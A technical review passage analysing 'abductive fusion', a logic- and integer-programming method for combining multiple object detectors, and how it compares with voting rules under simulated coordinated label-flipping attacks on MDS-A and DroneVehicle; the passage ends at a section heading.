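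Xi and colleagues also learned correction rules, which replace a flagged label with another one. Shakarian and colleagues explain why this often fails. Suppose that 40% of a detector's flagged "truck" detections really are trucks, 35% are buses and the rest are something else. Changing them all to "bus" adds detections that are only 35% correct, which lowers the precision of the "bus" class if it was above 35%. A rule can therefore be good at recognizing errors without offering a better label. Abductive fusion uses no correction rules and relies on the other detectors to supply the right label and recover some of the recall that the filter loses.

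### Learning the filter from a detector's own features

Hand-written conditions often need information that is missing in an unfamiliar place. To check whether a pedestrian is standing on a street, for example, a system needs a map of which pixels show the street. Leiva, Ma and colleagues replace such conditions with a label vector pool, an idea from *LVP-CLIP* (Ma, Ren and colleagues, 2024). *LVP-CLIP* adapted CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to learn new tasks one after another. It compared each new image with stored training images instead of written labels. Leiva, Ma and colleagues use the stored examples to estimate whether a detector's label is wrong.

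Shortly before a detector classifies the contents of a box, it represents them as a list of 1,024 numbers, called an embedding. Similar-looking objects tend to have similar embeddings. For each detector and class, the system collects the embeddings of the detector's training detections and sorts them into three clusters with k-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each item to the nearest cluster centre and recomputes the centres until they stop changing. The three centres become the prototypes of that class. One prototype would often be too few because a vehicle looks different from the front than from the side.

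For a new detection with embedding e, the system measures the distance to every prototype of every class:

φ(e) = (‖e − μ_{c,r}‖ for each class c and each r = 1, 2, 3)

With four classes, this gives 12 distances. A random forest, which combines many decision trees trained on random portions of the data, uses these distances to estimate the probability π that the detection is an error. A "truck" detection far from the truck prototypes and close to the bus prototypes should get a high π. Each detector has its own embedding space and a separate forest for each class, so six detectors with four classes need 24 forests. During training, a detection counts as an error if it matches no marked object of the same class at an IoU of at least 0.5, so the forests learn from false alarms as well as wrong labels.

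The rules' only condition is that π reaches a threshold τ. The rule learner chooses thresholds from a grid, but any detection that reaches a high threshold also reaches the lower ones, so the chosen thresholds act as a single cutoff for each detector and class. A higher ε allows a lower cutoff, which discards more detections.

Averaged over detectors, classes and the 15 MDS-A test sets, this filter had a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.19. For a detector with 20 errors among 100 detections, it would flag about five detections, four of them correctly, and miss 16 errors. The filter worked best for the detector trained on clear images, with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.25, and worst for the one trained on snow, with 0.61 and 0.13. One likely reason for the low recall is that the forests learn from each detector's mistakes on its own training images. The detector probably makes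 fewer mistakes on those images than in unfamiliar weather, and different kinds of mistakes.

A precision of 0.74 is also close to the point below which filtering no longer raises F1. The average single detector had an F1 of 0.48, so discarding detections raises its F1 only if more than 76% of those discarded are wrong. The filter would therefore probably leave a single detector's F1 almost unchanged.

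### From detections to a logic program

The next stage expresses the outputs of all detectors as statements in a logic program. It needs to know which boxes show the same object, which in the experiments came from matching them with the ground truth. Let f_i(ω) = c mean that detector i assigns class c to object ω. Three rules then determine the labels:

error(i, c, ω) ← f_i(ω) = c ∧ π_{i,c}(ω) ≥ τ

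assign(c, ω) ← f_i(ω) = c ∧ ¬error(i, c, ω) ∧ accept(i, c)

¬assign(c′, ω) ← assign(c, ω), for every other class c′

The error rule is the learned filter. The assign rule gives an object a label if at least one detector reports that label, the filter has not flagged the report, and the system accepts that detector's outputs for that class. The last rule, that an object cannot belong to two classes, is the only domain knowledge in the program, and it holds in any environment where the classes are mutually exclusive.

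The program initially accepts any label that has at least one unflagged report, as the affirmative rule does. If one detector reports "truck" and another reports "bus" for the same object, both labels enter the program and contradict each other.

The accept statements act as switches that the system can turn on or off. Six detectors and four classes give 24 switches and almost 17 million possible settings. Each setting H is a hypothesis about which outputs to trust. The system looks for the hypothesis that assigns the most labels while keeping the rate of contradictions within an inconsistency budget δ:

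maximize Pred(H) subject to Inc(H) ≤ δ

Leiva, Ma and colleagues give three reasons for maximizing the number of labels. Well-trained detectors are usually right, so a good explanation should reject few of their outputs. More labels also mean higher recall. Finally, the filter should already have removed many of the errors, but this reason is weak because the filter misses about four errors in five.

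### The integer program

To find the best hypothesis exactly, both papers translate the problem into an integer program, an optimization problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Here every variable is 0 or 1. The version by Leiva, Ma and colleagues is:

maximize Σ A(c, ω) over all objects and classes, subject to

1. X(ω, f, c) ≤ 1 − Elim(f, c)
2. X(ω, f, c) · pred(f, c, ω) ≤ A(c, ω)
3. A(c, ω) ≤ Σ_f X(ω, f, c) · pred(f, c, ω)
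4. A(c, ω) + A(c′, ω) − 1 ≤ Con(ω, c, c′)
5. Σ_c A(c, ω) ≥ 1
6. Σ Con(ω, c, c′) ≤ δ · Σ A(c, ω)

A(c, ω) is 1 if object ω receives label c. The constant pred records which reports are available, and X is 1 if the program uses a given report. Setting Elim(f, c) to 1 rejects everything that detector f assigns to class c, which corresponds to turning off an accept switch. Constraints 2 and 3 assign a label exactly when the program uses at least one report that supports it. Constraint 4 records a conflict when an object has two labels, and constraint 6 limits the total number of conflicts.

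Constraint 5 requires every object to keep at least one label. If the filter has flagged every report of an object, that object cannot keep a label, and the program has no solution. Objects without a surviving report must therefore be left out before solving.

Suppose 1,000 objects have at least one surviving label and many have two. With δ = 0.1, up to 111 objects can keep both, because 111 conflicts are just under 10% of the resulting 1,111 labels. A third label on the same object would contradict both existing ones and add two conflicts. The program therefore gives second labels to as many objects as possible before it gives any object a third.

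Leiva, Ngu and colleagues print the last constraint differently, as Σ Con ≤ δ. Because the number of conflicts is a whole number, this would forbid every conflict whenever δ is below 1, and all such values would give the same result. Yet they report that F1 on MDS-A_1 was highest with δ between 0.1 and 0.3, so their code presumably scaled the budget to the number of objects or labels.

### Greedy search, tie-break and running time

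Integer programs of this kind can take a very long time to solve in the worst case, so both papers also offer a greedy search. For each combination of detector and class in turn, the search tries several values of ε, adds the labels that survive the filter to those already accepted, and checks the rate of contradictions. It keeps the value that adds the most labels within the budget. If no value adds labels without exceeding the budget, it rejects that detector's outputs for that class. With six detectors, four classes and the 11 values of ε that Leiva, Ngu and colleagues tried, the search checks 264 candidates.

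The search generally chooses the mildest filter that the budget allows, since milder filters keep more labels. Its result can also depend on the order in which it processes the detectors. If the budget is zero and the search accepts one detector's "bus" label for an object, it can't accept another detector's "truck" label for the same object. It must then apply a filter strict enough to remove that label, or reject all of the second detector's "truck" labels. If it had processed the second detector first, it would have kept "truck" and excluded "bus".

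Both methods can leave an object with several labels, and the optional tie-break then keeps the label from the most confident detector.

In tests by Leiva, Ma and colleagues on a server without a graphics processor, the greedy search with tie-break took 1.9 to 19.7 seconds per MDS-A test set, or 1.4 to 3.0 milliseconds per object. The integer program took 264 to 349 seconds, although the test sets ranged from 1,300 to 6,700 detected objects, so most of that time probably went into starting the solver, as they suggest. They report that it took 0.21 seconds per object on the smallest set and 0.005 on the largest. But even the shortest time, 264 seconds, is 0.04 seconds per object when divided among 6,700 objects, so 0.005 is probably a misprint for 0.05. These times exclude running the detectors, and even the greedy search may be too slow for a vehicle that has to respond to every video frame.

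### One truck and two flipped labels

Suppose three detectors locate the same truck, and an attacker makes two of them label it "bus". Detector 1 reports "bus" with a confidence of 0.88, detector 2 reports "bus" with 0.91, and detector 3 reports "truck" with 0.84. A plurality vote returns "bus" by two to one.

Abductive fusion runs the two false reports through its forests for "bus". If the attacker changed only the labels, the embeddings are still those of a truck and should lie closer to the truck prototypes than to the bus prototypes. This could make a flipped label easier to recognize than an ordinary error, where the detector usually chose the wrong class because the object's embedding was misleading. The filter's recall of 0.19 comes from ordinary errors and may not apply to flipped labels.

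If the filter flags both false reports and leaves the correct one, "truck" is the only label available, so the integer program assigns it without conflict. The result then matches the one uncompromised detector instead of the two compromised ones, which is impossible under a plurality vote.

If the filter flags detector 1 but misses detector 2, one report of "bus" and one of "truck" remain. The program can keep both labels, which leaves one conflict, or keep only one. If it keeps both, the tie-break compares their confidences, 0.91 and 0.84, and returns "bus". It would return "truck" only if detector 3 were the more confident of the two.

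| Reports that the filter flags | Labels left | Result if the budget allows both | Result if the budget allows only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both false ones | truck | truck | truck |
| Only detector 1's | bus, truck | bus, by confidence | undetermined |
| None | bus, truck | bus, by confidence | undetermined |
| Only the correct one | bus | bus | bus |

Catching one of the two flips does not help here, because the remaining false report has the highest confidence of the three. In the last row, the filter causes the error by discarding the only correct report.

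### Whether the objective prefers either label

The entries marked "undetermined" are based on a reading of the printed integer program, not on a finding by Leiva and colleagues. Their code may contain constraints that the papers omit.

Each assigned label adds 1 to the objective, so keeping either "truck" or "bus" adds 1, and keeping both adds 2 but creates one conflict. The program therefore keeps both while the budget allows it. When the object can have only one label, "truck" and "bus" give equally good solutions, and the result depends on which one the solver happens to return. The number of detectors behind a label makes no difference, because A(c, ω) is 1 whether one detector supports the label or five do. The program also does not use confidence scores.

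The filter thus determines the outcome of a conflict if it removes one side. Otherwise, the outcome depends on the tie-break or the solver's arbitrary choice. With a large budget, the procedure amounts to discarding the flagged reports and taking the label of the most confident remaining detector.

Leiva, Ma and colleagues say their method accepts detections based on consistency instead of counts. The program printed in their paper does ignore counts, so two matching false labels have no advantage over one correct label. But its consistency constraint only limits how many conflicting labels remain, and does not favor the correct one.

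The accept switches should constrain the solver more than they do in the printed integer program. In the logic program, accepting a detector's outputs for a class means accepting every one that the filter did not flag. In the integer program, constraint 1 prevents the use of rejected reports but does not require the use of accepted ones, so the solver can leave every switch on and ignore individual reports as needed.

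Under the logical definition, the choice for one object affects others. Suppose that the budget is zero and the truck in the example causes the only conflict. Keeping "truck" means rejecting every "bus" from detectors 1 and 2, and keeping "bus" means rejecting every "truck" from detector 3. If only detectors 1 and 2 report 40 other buses, and only detector 3 reports 60 other trucks, the best hypothesis keeps "truck", with 61 labels against 41. The objective therefore favors the label whose detectors contribute more other objects, which is at best indirect evidence about this object. A detector that contradicted the others on many objects would use up much of the budget and be more likely to be rejected, which is closer to trusting consistent detectors. The greedy search uses the switches in this way, within the limits of its processing order.

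Tests without the tie-break don't show how the integer program chooses between conflicting labels. Leiva, Ngu and colleagues found that removing the tie-break made no difference to the integer program but reduced the greedy search's performance by 10% to 17%. Leiva, Ma and colleagues also found almost no difference for the integer program, which they attribute to it leaving very few objects with more than one label. Either few conflicts remained after the filter, or the budget was tight enough to remove them before the tie-break. In the second case, the printed formulas don't determine which label was kept.

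### Results on unattacked images

In the version published in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026, Leiva, Ngu and colleagues report that abductive fusion improved on the best single detector by an average of 13.6% in F1 and 16.6% in accuracy. These are relative gains, which can look large when scores are low. On AM_1, the hardest test set, F1 rose from 0.18 to 0.21, which is a relative gain of 17% but only three percentage points.

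In the follow-up, ordinary voting achieved a gain of this size. The best single newer detector averaged 0.55 over the 15 test sets. The integer program with tie-break averaged 0.632, about 15% better, and the plurality vote averaged 0.636, about 16% better. The greedy search with tie-break also averaged 0.64. To two decimals, the integer program was ahead of the plurality vote on one test set, level on nine and behind on five. The gain in the first paper probably came largely from combining detectors trained for different weather, which its weak majority-vote baseline did not benefit from.

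This tie fits the reading of the integer program. Both methods label every object that at least one detector found, except objects whose reports were all discarded by the filter. They can differ only on those objects and on objects with conflicting labels. The plurality vote already scored close to the ideal rule described earlier, so abductive fusion had little room to improve on it.

The filter's effect is easier to see on DroneVehicle, where the two detectors almost never disagreed about a class. Fusion had a precision of 0.792 and a recall of 0.584, compared with 0.785 and 0.588 for the plurality vote. For every 1,000 real objects, fusion accepted about 12 fewer detections, of which about eight were wrong and four correct. At an F1 of 0.672, discarding detections leaves the score almost unchanged if about a third of them are correct. That was the share here, and both methods scored 0.672.

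Leiva, Ma and colleagues write that natural disagreements between the weather detectors produced "strong clean-data wins" on MDS-A. Those wins are only over single detectors and the quorum and strict votes, so the case for the added complexity of consistency-based fusion depends on how it performs under attack.

### Learned filters against hand-written ones

Leiva, Ma and colleagues ran the same fusion procedure with the learned filter and with hand-written conditions to test whether the filter can replace them. The table gives F1 for the integer program with tie-break and, for comparison, the plurality vote's score to two decimals.

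| Test set | Hand-written filter | Learned filter | Plurality vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDS-A_1 | 0.7534 | 0.7538 | 0.76 |
| UM_1 | 0.7206 | 0.7214 | 0.72 |
| MM_1 | 0.7314 | 0.7307 | 0.73 |
| AM_1 | 0.3438 | 0.3420 | 0.34 |

The two filters' scores never differ by more than 0.002, so on these images a system can do without street maps and typical object sizes with almost no loss in score. The small difference is weak evidence that the learned filter is as good at finding errors, because the plurality vote, which uses no filter, scores about the same. If filtering hardly affects the final result, two filters of quite different quality could score the same.

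The learned and hand-written filters flagged mostly different detections. On MDS-A_1 with ε = 0.5, the learned filter alone flagged 3,347 detections, the hand-written filter alone flagged 4,921, and both flagged 405, or 4.7% of all flagged detections. According to Leiva, Ma and colleagues, the learned filter catches objects that look unusual to a particular detector, while the hand-written filter catches boxes with an implausible position or shape. Different false alarms may also contribute to the low overlap, since the counts appear to include correct detections flagged by mistake.

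Combining the two filters did not help, even though they are so different. On AM_1, the learned filter reached an F1 of 0.342 and the hand-written one 0.344. Discarding every detection that either filter flagged lowered F1 to 0.330, and discarding only those that both flagged lowered it to 0.329. Leiva, Ma and colleagues attribute the losses to overly aggressive filtering. That would explain the first result, but requiring both flags discards fewer detections than either filter alone, so F1 should have stayed close to the plurality vote's 0.34.

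## Simulated coordinated label flipping: votes and consistency-based fusion compared

In August 2026, Leiva, Ma and colleagues published a test of the voting rules and both versions of abductive fusion under simulated coordinated label flipping. The simulated attacker targets each marked object with probability p, the flip rate. For each attacked object, it randomly draws three of the six MDS-A detectors and one wrong class, and makes all three detectors report that class. The researchers raised p from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 and ran each setting with three random seeds. The filters were trained on unattacked data and were not retrained for the attack.

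The table gives each method's F1, averaged over the 15 test sets, and the share of its unattacked score that it loses at p = 0.9.

| Method | p = 0 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.9 | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average single detector | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 46% |
| Best single detector | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 44% |
| Plurality vote | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 45% |
| Plurality without tie-break | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 60% |
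| Quorum vote | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 46% |
| Strict vote | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 48% |
| Integer program, with or without tie-break | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 33% |
| Greedy search with tie-break | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 42% |
| Greedy search without tie-break | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 43% |

The integer program performed best. At p = 0.9 it beat the plurality vote on all 15 test sets, by 0.03 to 0.10, although these results are not independent because the sets share the same simulator and the same six detectors. The greedy search was only 0.02 ahead of the plurality vote on average and level with it on AM_1, the hardest set.

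### Why the votes lose almost half of their score

The single-detector results are the easiest to check. An attacker who picks three of the six detectors at random flips any given detector's label on p/2 of the objects, or 45% at p = 0.9. Each flip makes a correct label wrong without changing the number of boxes, so F1 should fall to 55% of its old value. For the best detector, that means a drop from 0.55 to about 0.30, close to the reported 0.31. The same calculation for the average detector gives 0.26, which matches the reported value.

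This agreement settles two details that the published description leaves open. The attacker evidently relabels existing boxes without adding any where a detector missed the object. Adding boxes would have lowered the F1 of a detector with 90% precision from 0.55 to about 0.26. The attacker also seems to draw from all six detectors, including those that missed the object. If it drew only from detectors with a box, every label on an object found by three or fewer detectors would be false, and single detectors would have lost more than they did.

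An attack therefore often produces fewer than three false labels. Suppose k of the six detectors found an object and all k labelled it correctly. Counting the possible draws then gives the chances after an attack.

| Detectors that found the object | Right label leads | Tie | Wrong label leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 3 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
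| 5 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 6 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The right and the wrong label lead equally often in every row, because the attacker controls exactly half of the ensemble. If the tie-break is no better than a coin toss, the plurality vote gets half of the attacked objects wrong, whatever k is. Its F1 should then fall by the same proportion as a single detector's, from 0.636 to 0.35, which matches the reported figure. The predictions for p = 0.4 and p = 0.8 (0.51 and 0.38) also match. So the vote neither protected against this attack nor made its effect worse, and its F1 stayed above the best single detector's at every flip rate.

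Without the tie-break, the plurality vote returns nothing when two labels tie. Its score of 0.25 implies that roughly half of the attacked objects ended in a tie. The tie-break would have labeled half of these correctly, and when scores are this low, keeping detections that are 50% correct raises the score. This is why the version with the tie-break scored 0.10 higher. On unattacked images, the two versions differed by at most 0.01.

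Flipping labels does not change which objects have at least four boxes, so the quorum vote accepts the same objects as before. It mislabels half of the attacked ones, and its score falls from 0.46 to 0.25. The strict vote ends slightly lower because it may give an attacked object no label. For example, if four detectors found an object and the attacker flips two of their labels, the vote has two right labels, two wrong ones and two missing boxes.

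The experiment did not include the consensus rule, under which a three-to-three split produces no output. That rule would have returned very few of the attacker's labels, but its recall would have been even lower than the quorum vote's.

### What fusion adds on an attacked object

F1 over all objects combines attacked and unattacked ones. The plurality vote loses half of the labels it would otherwise have got right on attacked objects, so the same calculation can be applied to fusion, assuming fusion returns about as many labels under attack as before. At p = 0.9, the integer program keeps the right label for about 63% of these objects and the greedy search for about 54%.

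If the detectors and classes are interchangeable, no rule that uses only the vote counts could reach 63%, because a three-to-three split between "vehicle" and "construction" looks the same whichever label is false. The extra 13 percentage points must come from something else, probably the filter, which uses the detectors' internal features.

Fusion's advantage over voting shrinks as attacks become rarer. Based on the scores on the individual test sets, the integer program kept the right label for about 55% of the attacked objects at p = 0.2, 57% at p = 0.4 and 63% at p = 0.9, while the plurality vote stayed at about 50%. The published results do not explain the trend. One possible reason is that the experimenters chose the inconsistency budget or the strictness of the filter separately for each flip rate. In the earlier study without attacks, Leiva, Ngu and colleagues chose budgets of 0.1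 to 0.3 after comparing many values on the test sets themselves. If the later study also tuned on its test sets, that gave fusion an advantage over the votes, which have nothing to tune. Repeating the comparison with one budget and one strictness, both fixed on separate validation images, would remove this doubt.

The trend matters because a flip rate of 0.9 is unrealistic. Someone who wants a drone to mistake a particular vehicle attacks only a few objects. At p = 0.1, fusion and the plurality vote both score 0.60, and flipping one object in a thousand would not noticeably change the average F1. A more useful test would set p to about 0.01, use far more images, and report how often each method labels the attacked objects correctly.

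### The two-detector test

The DroneVehicle simulation uses one colour and one infrared detector. For each attacked object, the attacker picks one of the two detectors and replaces that detector's label with a random wrong class. The table compares the scores.

| Method | p = 0 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search with tie-break | 0.672 | 0.410 |
| Integer program with tie-break | 0.672 | 0.395 |
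| Plurality vote | 0.672 | 0.376 |
| Best single detector | 0.680 | 0.367 |
| Quorum vote | 0.644 | 0.360 |
| Plurality without tie-break | 0.672 | 0.16 |

The attacker again controls half of the ensemble, so the single detector and the two votes with a tie-break should keep about 55% of their scores. That gives 0.374, 0.370 and 0.354, close to the reported values.

The drop to 0.16 also follows from the earlier counts per 1,000 real objects. At p = 0.9, about 436 of the 484 objects that both detectors labelled correctly end in a one-to-one tie and get no label. That leaves 48 correct labels. Another 57 come from the 104 objects that only one detector labelled correctly, for a total of 105. The vote returns about 313 detections in all, so the score is 2 × 105/(1,000 + 313), or 0.16.

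Here the greedy search beat the plurality vote by 0.034 and the integer program beat it by 0.019, whereas the integer program did better than the greedy search on MDS-A. Leiva, Ma and colleagues call the two versions "unconstrained" in this test without defining the word. If they mean that no inconsistency budget applied, the gain would come from discarding suspect detections and then taking the most confident remaining label, not from consistency reasoning.

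### Claims that go beyond the tables

In the tables of Leiva, Ma and colleagues, the plurality vote has lost 0.29 in F1 by p = 0.9, and the integer program has lost 0.21, falling from 0.63 to 0.42. They write, however, that the plurality vote has lost roughly 0.10 to 0.15 by that point while the integer program "has barely moved". They may have been counting from p = 0.4, where the methods begin to separate, but even from there the plurality vote loses 0.16 and the integer program 0.10.

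They also state that the integer program is best or tied on every test set from p = 0.4 onwards, but the greedy search beats it by 0.01 on MDS-A_2 at p = 0.4 and on both MDS-A_1 and MDS-A_2 at p = 0.6. In the abstract, they make the weaker claim that their method has the highest F1 on every set once the flip rate exceeds 0.4. This is correct at the rates with published results for each set, if either version of fusion counts as their method. Their reported relative gain of 22% over the plurality vote at p = 0.9 is also correct.

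The quorum and strict votes start further from the best achievable score than the plurality vote does, but they move away from it more slowly, losing 0.21 and 0.22 against the plurality vote's 0.29. The paper's discussion says they move away faster. The best achievable score was the same for all methods, so its value cannot reverse this order. The discussion also describes the greedy search as "comfortably above" the plurality vote, which is generous for a lead of 0.02.

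The integer program beat the plurality vote by 5% on DroneVehicle and by 22% on MDS-A, so the description of DroneVehicle as the best case for fusion under attack is hard to defend for this method. The supplement's margin of about five points is the greedy search's lead over the quorum vote, which was not the strongest baseline.

### Half of the ensemble is a special case

Three of six detectors, like one of two, is half the ensemble, not a minority. By the margin rule, which *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) also uses, three flips turn a unanimous vote of six into a tie.

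Research on sensor networks treats this point as a boundary. In these networks, many sensors send short reports to a central computer, the fusion centre, and an attacker may control some of the sensors. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2013) proves that, for a choice between two hypotheses, the attacker can make the reports carry no information once half of the sensors are compromised. The best possible rule can then rely only on which hypothesis was more likely beforehand.

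An uncoordinated attacker needs a larger share of the sensors when there are more possible reports. *Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (Nadendla, Han and Varshney, 2013) considers attackers who don't know the true state and replace each report, which is one of M symbols, with one of the other M − 1 at random. They need (M − 1)/M of the sensors to make the reports useless, or half for two symbols and three quarters for four. The attacker in the MDS-A simulation knows the right class and makes every false label the same wrong class. It therefore needs only half of the detectors, even with four classes, to make a vote useless for choosing between those two labels.

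The experiment therefore compares the methods at the point where counting votes stops helping. With one or two of six detectors under attack, a plurality vote is usually still right, so a filter that also discards correct detections might do more harm than good. With four under attack, the false label would normally have a majority, and the filter would have to overturn it. Varying the number of flipped detectors from one to five would show when fusion is worth using.

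The random draw is another simplification, because an attacker who has broken into the data links of three detectors would make the same three report false labels every time. In the simulation, every detector reports false labels equally often in the long run, so a system cannot learn which ones to distrust. Nadendla and colleagues extend an earlier reputation scheme that does learn this, in which the fusion centre counts how often each sensor contradicts the final decision over a period of time and removes those that exceed a threshold. The final decision is a poor reference when half of the sensors collude, but the scheme would expose smaller groups. Abductive fusion could also turn off the accept switches of detectors that are always compromised. A run with the same detectors compromised throughout might therefore favour fusion more than the published run does, or less if the switches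 rejected the uncompromised detectors.

### The filter reads features that the attack leaves alone

The simulated attacker replaces the predicted class, but nothing in the published protocol changes the embedding that the filter reads, so a vehicle relabelled "nature" still has a vehicle's embedding. Leiva, Ma and colleagues say that the filter flags the flipped detections, but give its precision and recall only for ordinary errors.

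To make the detector report "nature", a printed pattern or an altered image would have to change the embedding as well as the label, because the detector's last layer computes the label from the embedding. The altered embedding will often lie nearer to the prototypes of the false class, and the mismatch that the filter relies on would then shrink or disappear.

If the attacker has instead tampered with the link between a detector and the combining program but left the embeddings unchanged, the program could recover every original label by applying a stored copy of each detector's last layer to the embedding it receives. This would bring the plurality vote back to 0.64, above the integer program's 0.42. But an attacker who can rewrite labels on the link can probably rewrite the embeddings too, and then neither the copied layer nor the filter is reliable.

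This is the most serious limit of the experiment, because it affects the only information that lets fusion beat a vote. To test it, researchers would have to create the flips by changing the images. Existing methods can optimize one altered image against several detectors at once so that, for example, they report a person as a car. The test should record how many flips the filter catches and include the recomputed label as a baseline for attacks on the link.

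### Confidence scores and ties

Leiva, Ma and colleagues do not say what confidence score a flipped detection receives, although the tie-break depends on it. The results suggest that flipped detections kept their original scores. The plurality vote's performance fell exactly as far as it would if the tie-break were right half the time, as one would expect if false and correct labels had similar scores.

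The plurality vote's score of 0.35 at p = 0.9 depends heavily on how ties are broken, which the protocol does not mention. Judging by the share of ties inferred above, the vote would have scored about 0.21 if forged scores had let the false label win every tie, and about 0.49 if the false label had lost them all.

Forged confidence scores should damage the integer program less than any vote that resolves ties by confidence. The program scored 0.42 with or without the tie-break, and neither its objective nor its filter uses confidence. The experiment did not test this possible advantage. Three runs would be enough to test it, with the flipped detections keeping their scores in the first, receiving random scores in the second, and receiving the maximum score in the third.

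By the same calculation, the plurality vote would need to resolve only about three out of four ties correctly, instead of two, to reach 0.42. Breaking ties by class frequency might provide part of that improvement. The attacker draws the wrong class at random, so when a common class and a rare one are tied, the common one is more likely to be right.

### Filter or consistency?

Abductive fusion has a filter and an optimization step, and the experiment does not separate their effects. None of the baselines applies a plurality vote to the filtered detections. Such a vote would use the same evidence about errors without an integer program, in a fraction of the time. If it also reached about 0.42, the robustness would come from the filter, whereas if it stayed near 0.35, the robustness would come from the optimization.

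The greedy search provides only ambiguous evidence. It uses the same learned error probabilities as fusion but reaches only 0.37, so how fusion uses them clearly matters. However, the greedy search prefers mild filters, which may have let more flipped labels through.

In the supplement to the earlier study, Leiva, Ngu and colleagues list a method labelled only "TB". This is presumably the tie-break without fusion, which would be part of the missing comparison. It averages 0.37 on unattacked images, against 0.47 for the integer program. But the TB scores equal those of the greedy search without tie-break on 14 of the 15 test sets and differ by 0.01 on the other. The column may be a mislabelled copy, so it is not good evidence about the tie-break alone. A proper comparison would pass the same filtered detections, at the same strictness, to a plurality vote, the tie-break alone and both versions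 of fusion.

### Weighted votes

All four votes in the experiment give every detector the same weight. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, describe the usual alternatives, which include weighted votes. A soft vote adds the probabilities that the models assign to each class, so a model that is 55% sure of a label contributes less than one that is 95% sure. The weighted soft vote combines the two and returns the class with the highest value of

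Σ wᵢ · gᵢ(c)

where wᵢ is the weight of model i and gᵢ(c) is the probability it gives to class c. Gao and colleagues base the weights on safety. They multiply the probability of each confusion by its severity, so that mistaking a speed limit of 20 for one of 70 costs a model more influence than mistaking one warning sign for another.

They tested these votes on three image classifiers, with attacks that altered the images themselves. They report that single models degraded considerably and the ensemble held up better, particularly with the weighted soft vote. Their classifiers label a sign that fills the image, so the results don't cover missing or badly placed boxes. But the votes would be easy to add to the MDS-A comparison.

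Reliability weights alone would probably help little against random flips. They would break a three-to-three tie in favour of the more accurate detectors, but the attacker is as likely to have picked the best three as the worst three. The soft vote is harder to predict because it depends on whether the attacker can change the detectors' probabilities or only the labels they report. Changing only the labels has no effect on the soft vote, since the probabilities still favour the right class. If the probabilities change too, the soft vote behaves more like a vote with a confidence tie-break. An experiment with soft votes would have to specify what the attacker can change.

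### Grouping boxes without the right answers

As in the tests on unattacked images, the experimenters used the marked objects to decide which boxes belonged together. The attack also works through the marked objects one by one, so all the false labels are correctly grouped with the right ones, and the attacker never moves or removes a box or invents an object.

In a working system, an attacker could shift a mislabelled box slightly so that it forms a group of its own. The system would then report two objects, one labelled correctly and one falsely. Consistency-based fusion would not detect a contradiction, because its only rule forbids two classes for the same object. A plurality vote would fail in the same way, so it is unclear which method would lose more. Rerunning the attack with boxes grouped by their overlap with one another, and with every unmatched detection counted as a false alarm,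 would show which method loses more and whether the plurality vote's score on MDS-A depends on removing unmatched detections.

### An attacker who does not adapt

The simulated attacker knows the true class but does not take the filter into account. It picks the wrong class at random, which is often a poor choice. A vehicle relabelled "pedestrian" may be far from every pedestrian prototype, while another false label might pass the filter. The filters also differ in quality, so an informed attacker would prefer to attack detectors with weak filters, such as the detector trained on snow.

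According to *A Message Passing Approach for Decision Fusion in Adversarial Multi-Sensor Networks* (2017), constantly flipping reports is not always the best strategy for compromised sensors, because it makes them easier to identify. Attacks designed to evade a consistency check can also be very effective. *ADC* (2021) demonstrated this against a detector that checks whether objects fit their context.

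A simple adaptive version of the MDS-A experiment would let the attacker run the filters. For each object, the attacker would try all 20 sets of three detectors with each of the three wrong classes, and choose the combination that the filters are least likely to flag. This takes 60 trials per object and no new training. A second version would let the attacker first flip the labels of other objects to use up the inconsistency budget. If the integer program stayed near 0.42 in both versions, the case for it would be much stronger.

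### Replications and the closest other experiment

No one appears to have replicated the experiment or published a review of it so far, and no other study appears to flip the outputs of several object detectors in this way. Leiva, Ngu and colleagues did not test any attack, but they released the code for their version of abductive fusion, which should make some of the missing comparisons fairly easy to run.

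The closest other experiment uses classifiers. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) studies a server that sends each query to several models owned by different parties and combines their answers. For each query, up to f of the n models may return arbitrary probabilities, where f is less than half of n. The server does not know which models these are, and they can change from one query to the next, as in the MDS-A simulation.

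One of their defences is a trimmed mean. For each class, the server sorts the probabilities from all models, removes the f highest and the f lowest, and averages the rest. Dhasade and colleagues prove that corrupted answers cannot change the result on a query if the average of the honest answers favours its top class over the next by at least

2σ × (√(κn/(n − f)) + √(f/(n − f))), where κ = 6f/(n − 2f) × (1 + f/(n − 2f))

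and σ measures how much the models' uncorrupted probabilities differ from one another. For 17 models of which four are corrupt, the required lead is 5.6σ. For six models of which two are corrupt, it is 9.9σ, so even a perfectly confident ensemble is covered only if its members almost agree. For three of six, κ is infinite and trimming removes all six values. The guarantee ends at the share of corrupted models that Leiva, Ma and colleagues chose for their test.

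Dhasade and colleagues also trained a neural network to combine the answers. It treats the models alike, whatever their order, and learned from examples in which some answers were corrupt. They tested it on 17 classifiers, four of them corrupt, and recorded its accuracy under the worst of five attacks. Compared with using neither protection, training on corrupt answers and trimming together raised accuracy from 47.4% to 68.0% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy rose from 46.0% to 51.4% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and only from 76.4% to 77.5% on news articles.

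This combiner uses no internal features of the models, so it does not depend on those features being free from tampering. It has not been tested with missing boxes, overlapping objects or an attacker who controls half of the ensemble. It would be a natural alternative to abductive fusion when two of six detectors are under attack, if its training included queries for which some models return no output.

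## Other consistency checks, and attackers who know about them

The only domain rule in abductive fusion is that an object cannot belong to two classes, so a false label reported by every detector does not violate it. Other systems compare a detection with the surrounding objects, the object's movement from frame to frame, or general facts about what things look like. Against these checks, an attacker who made every detector label a truck as a bus would still have to make that label fit the truck's surroundings.

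### Fit with the rest of the scene

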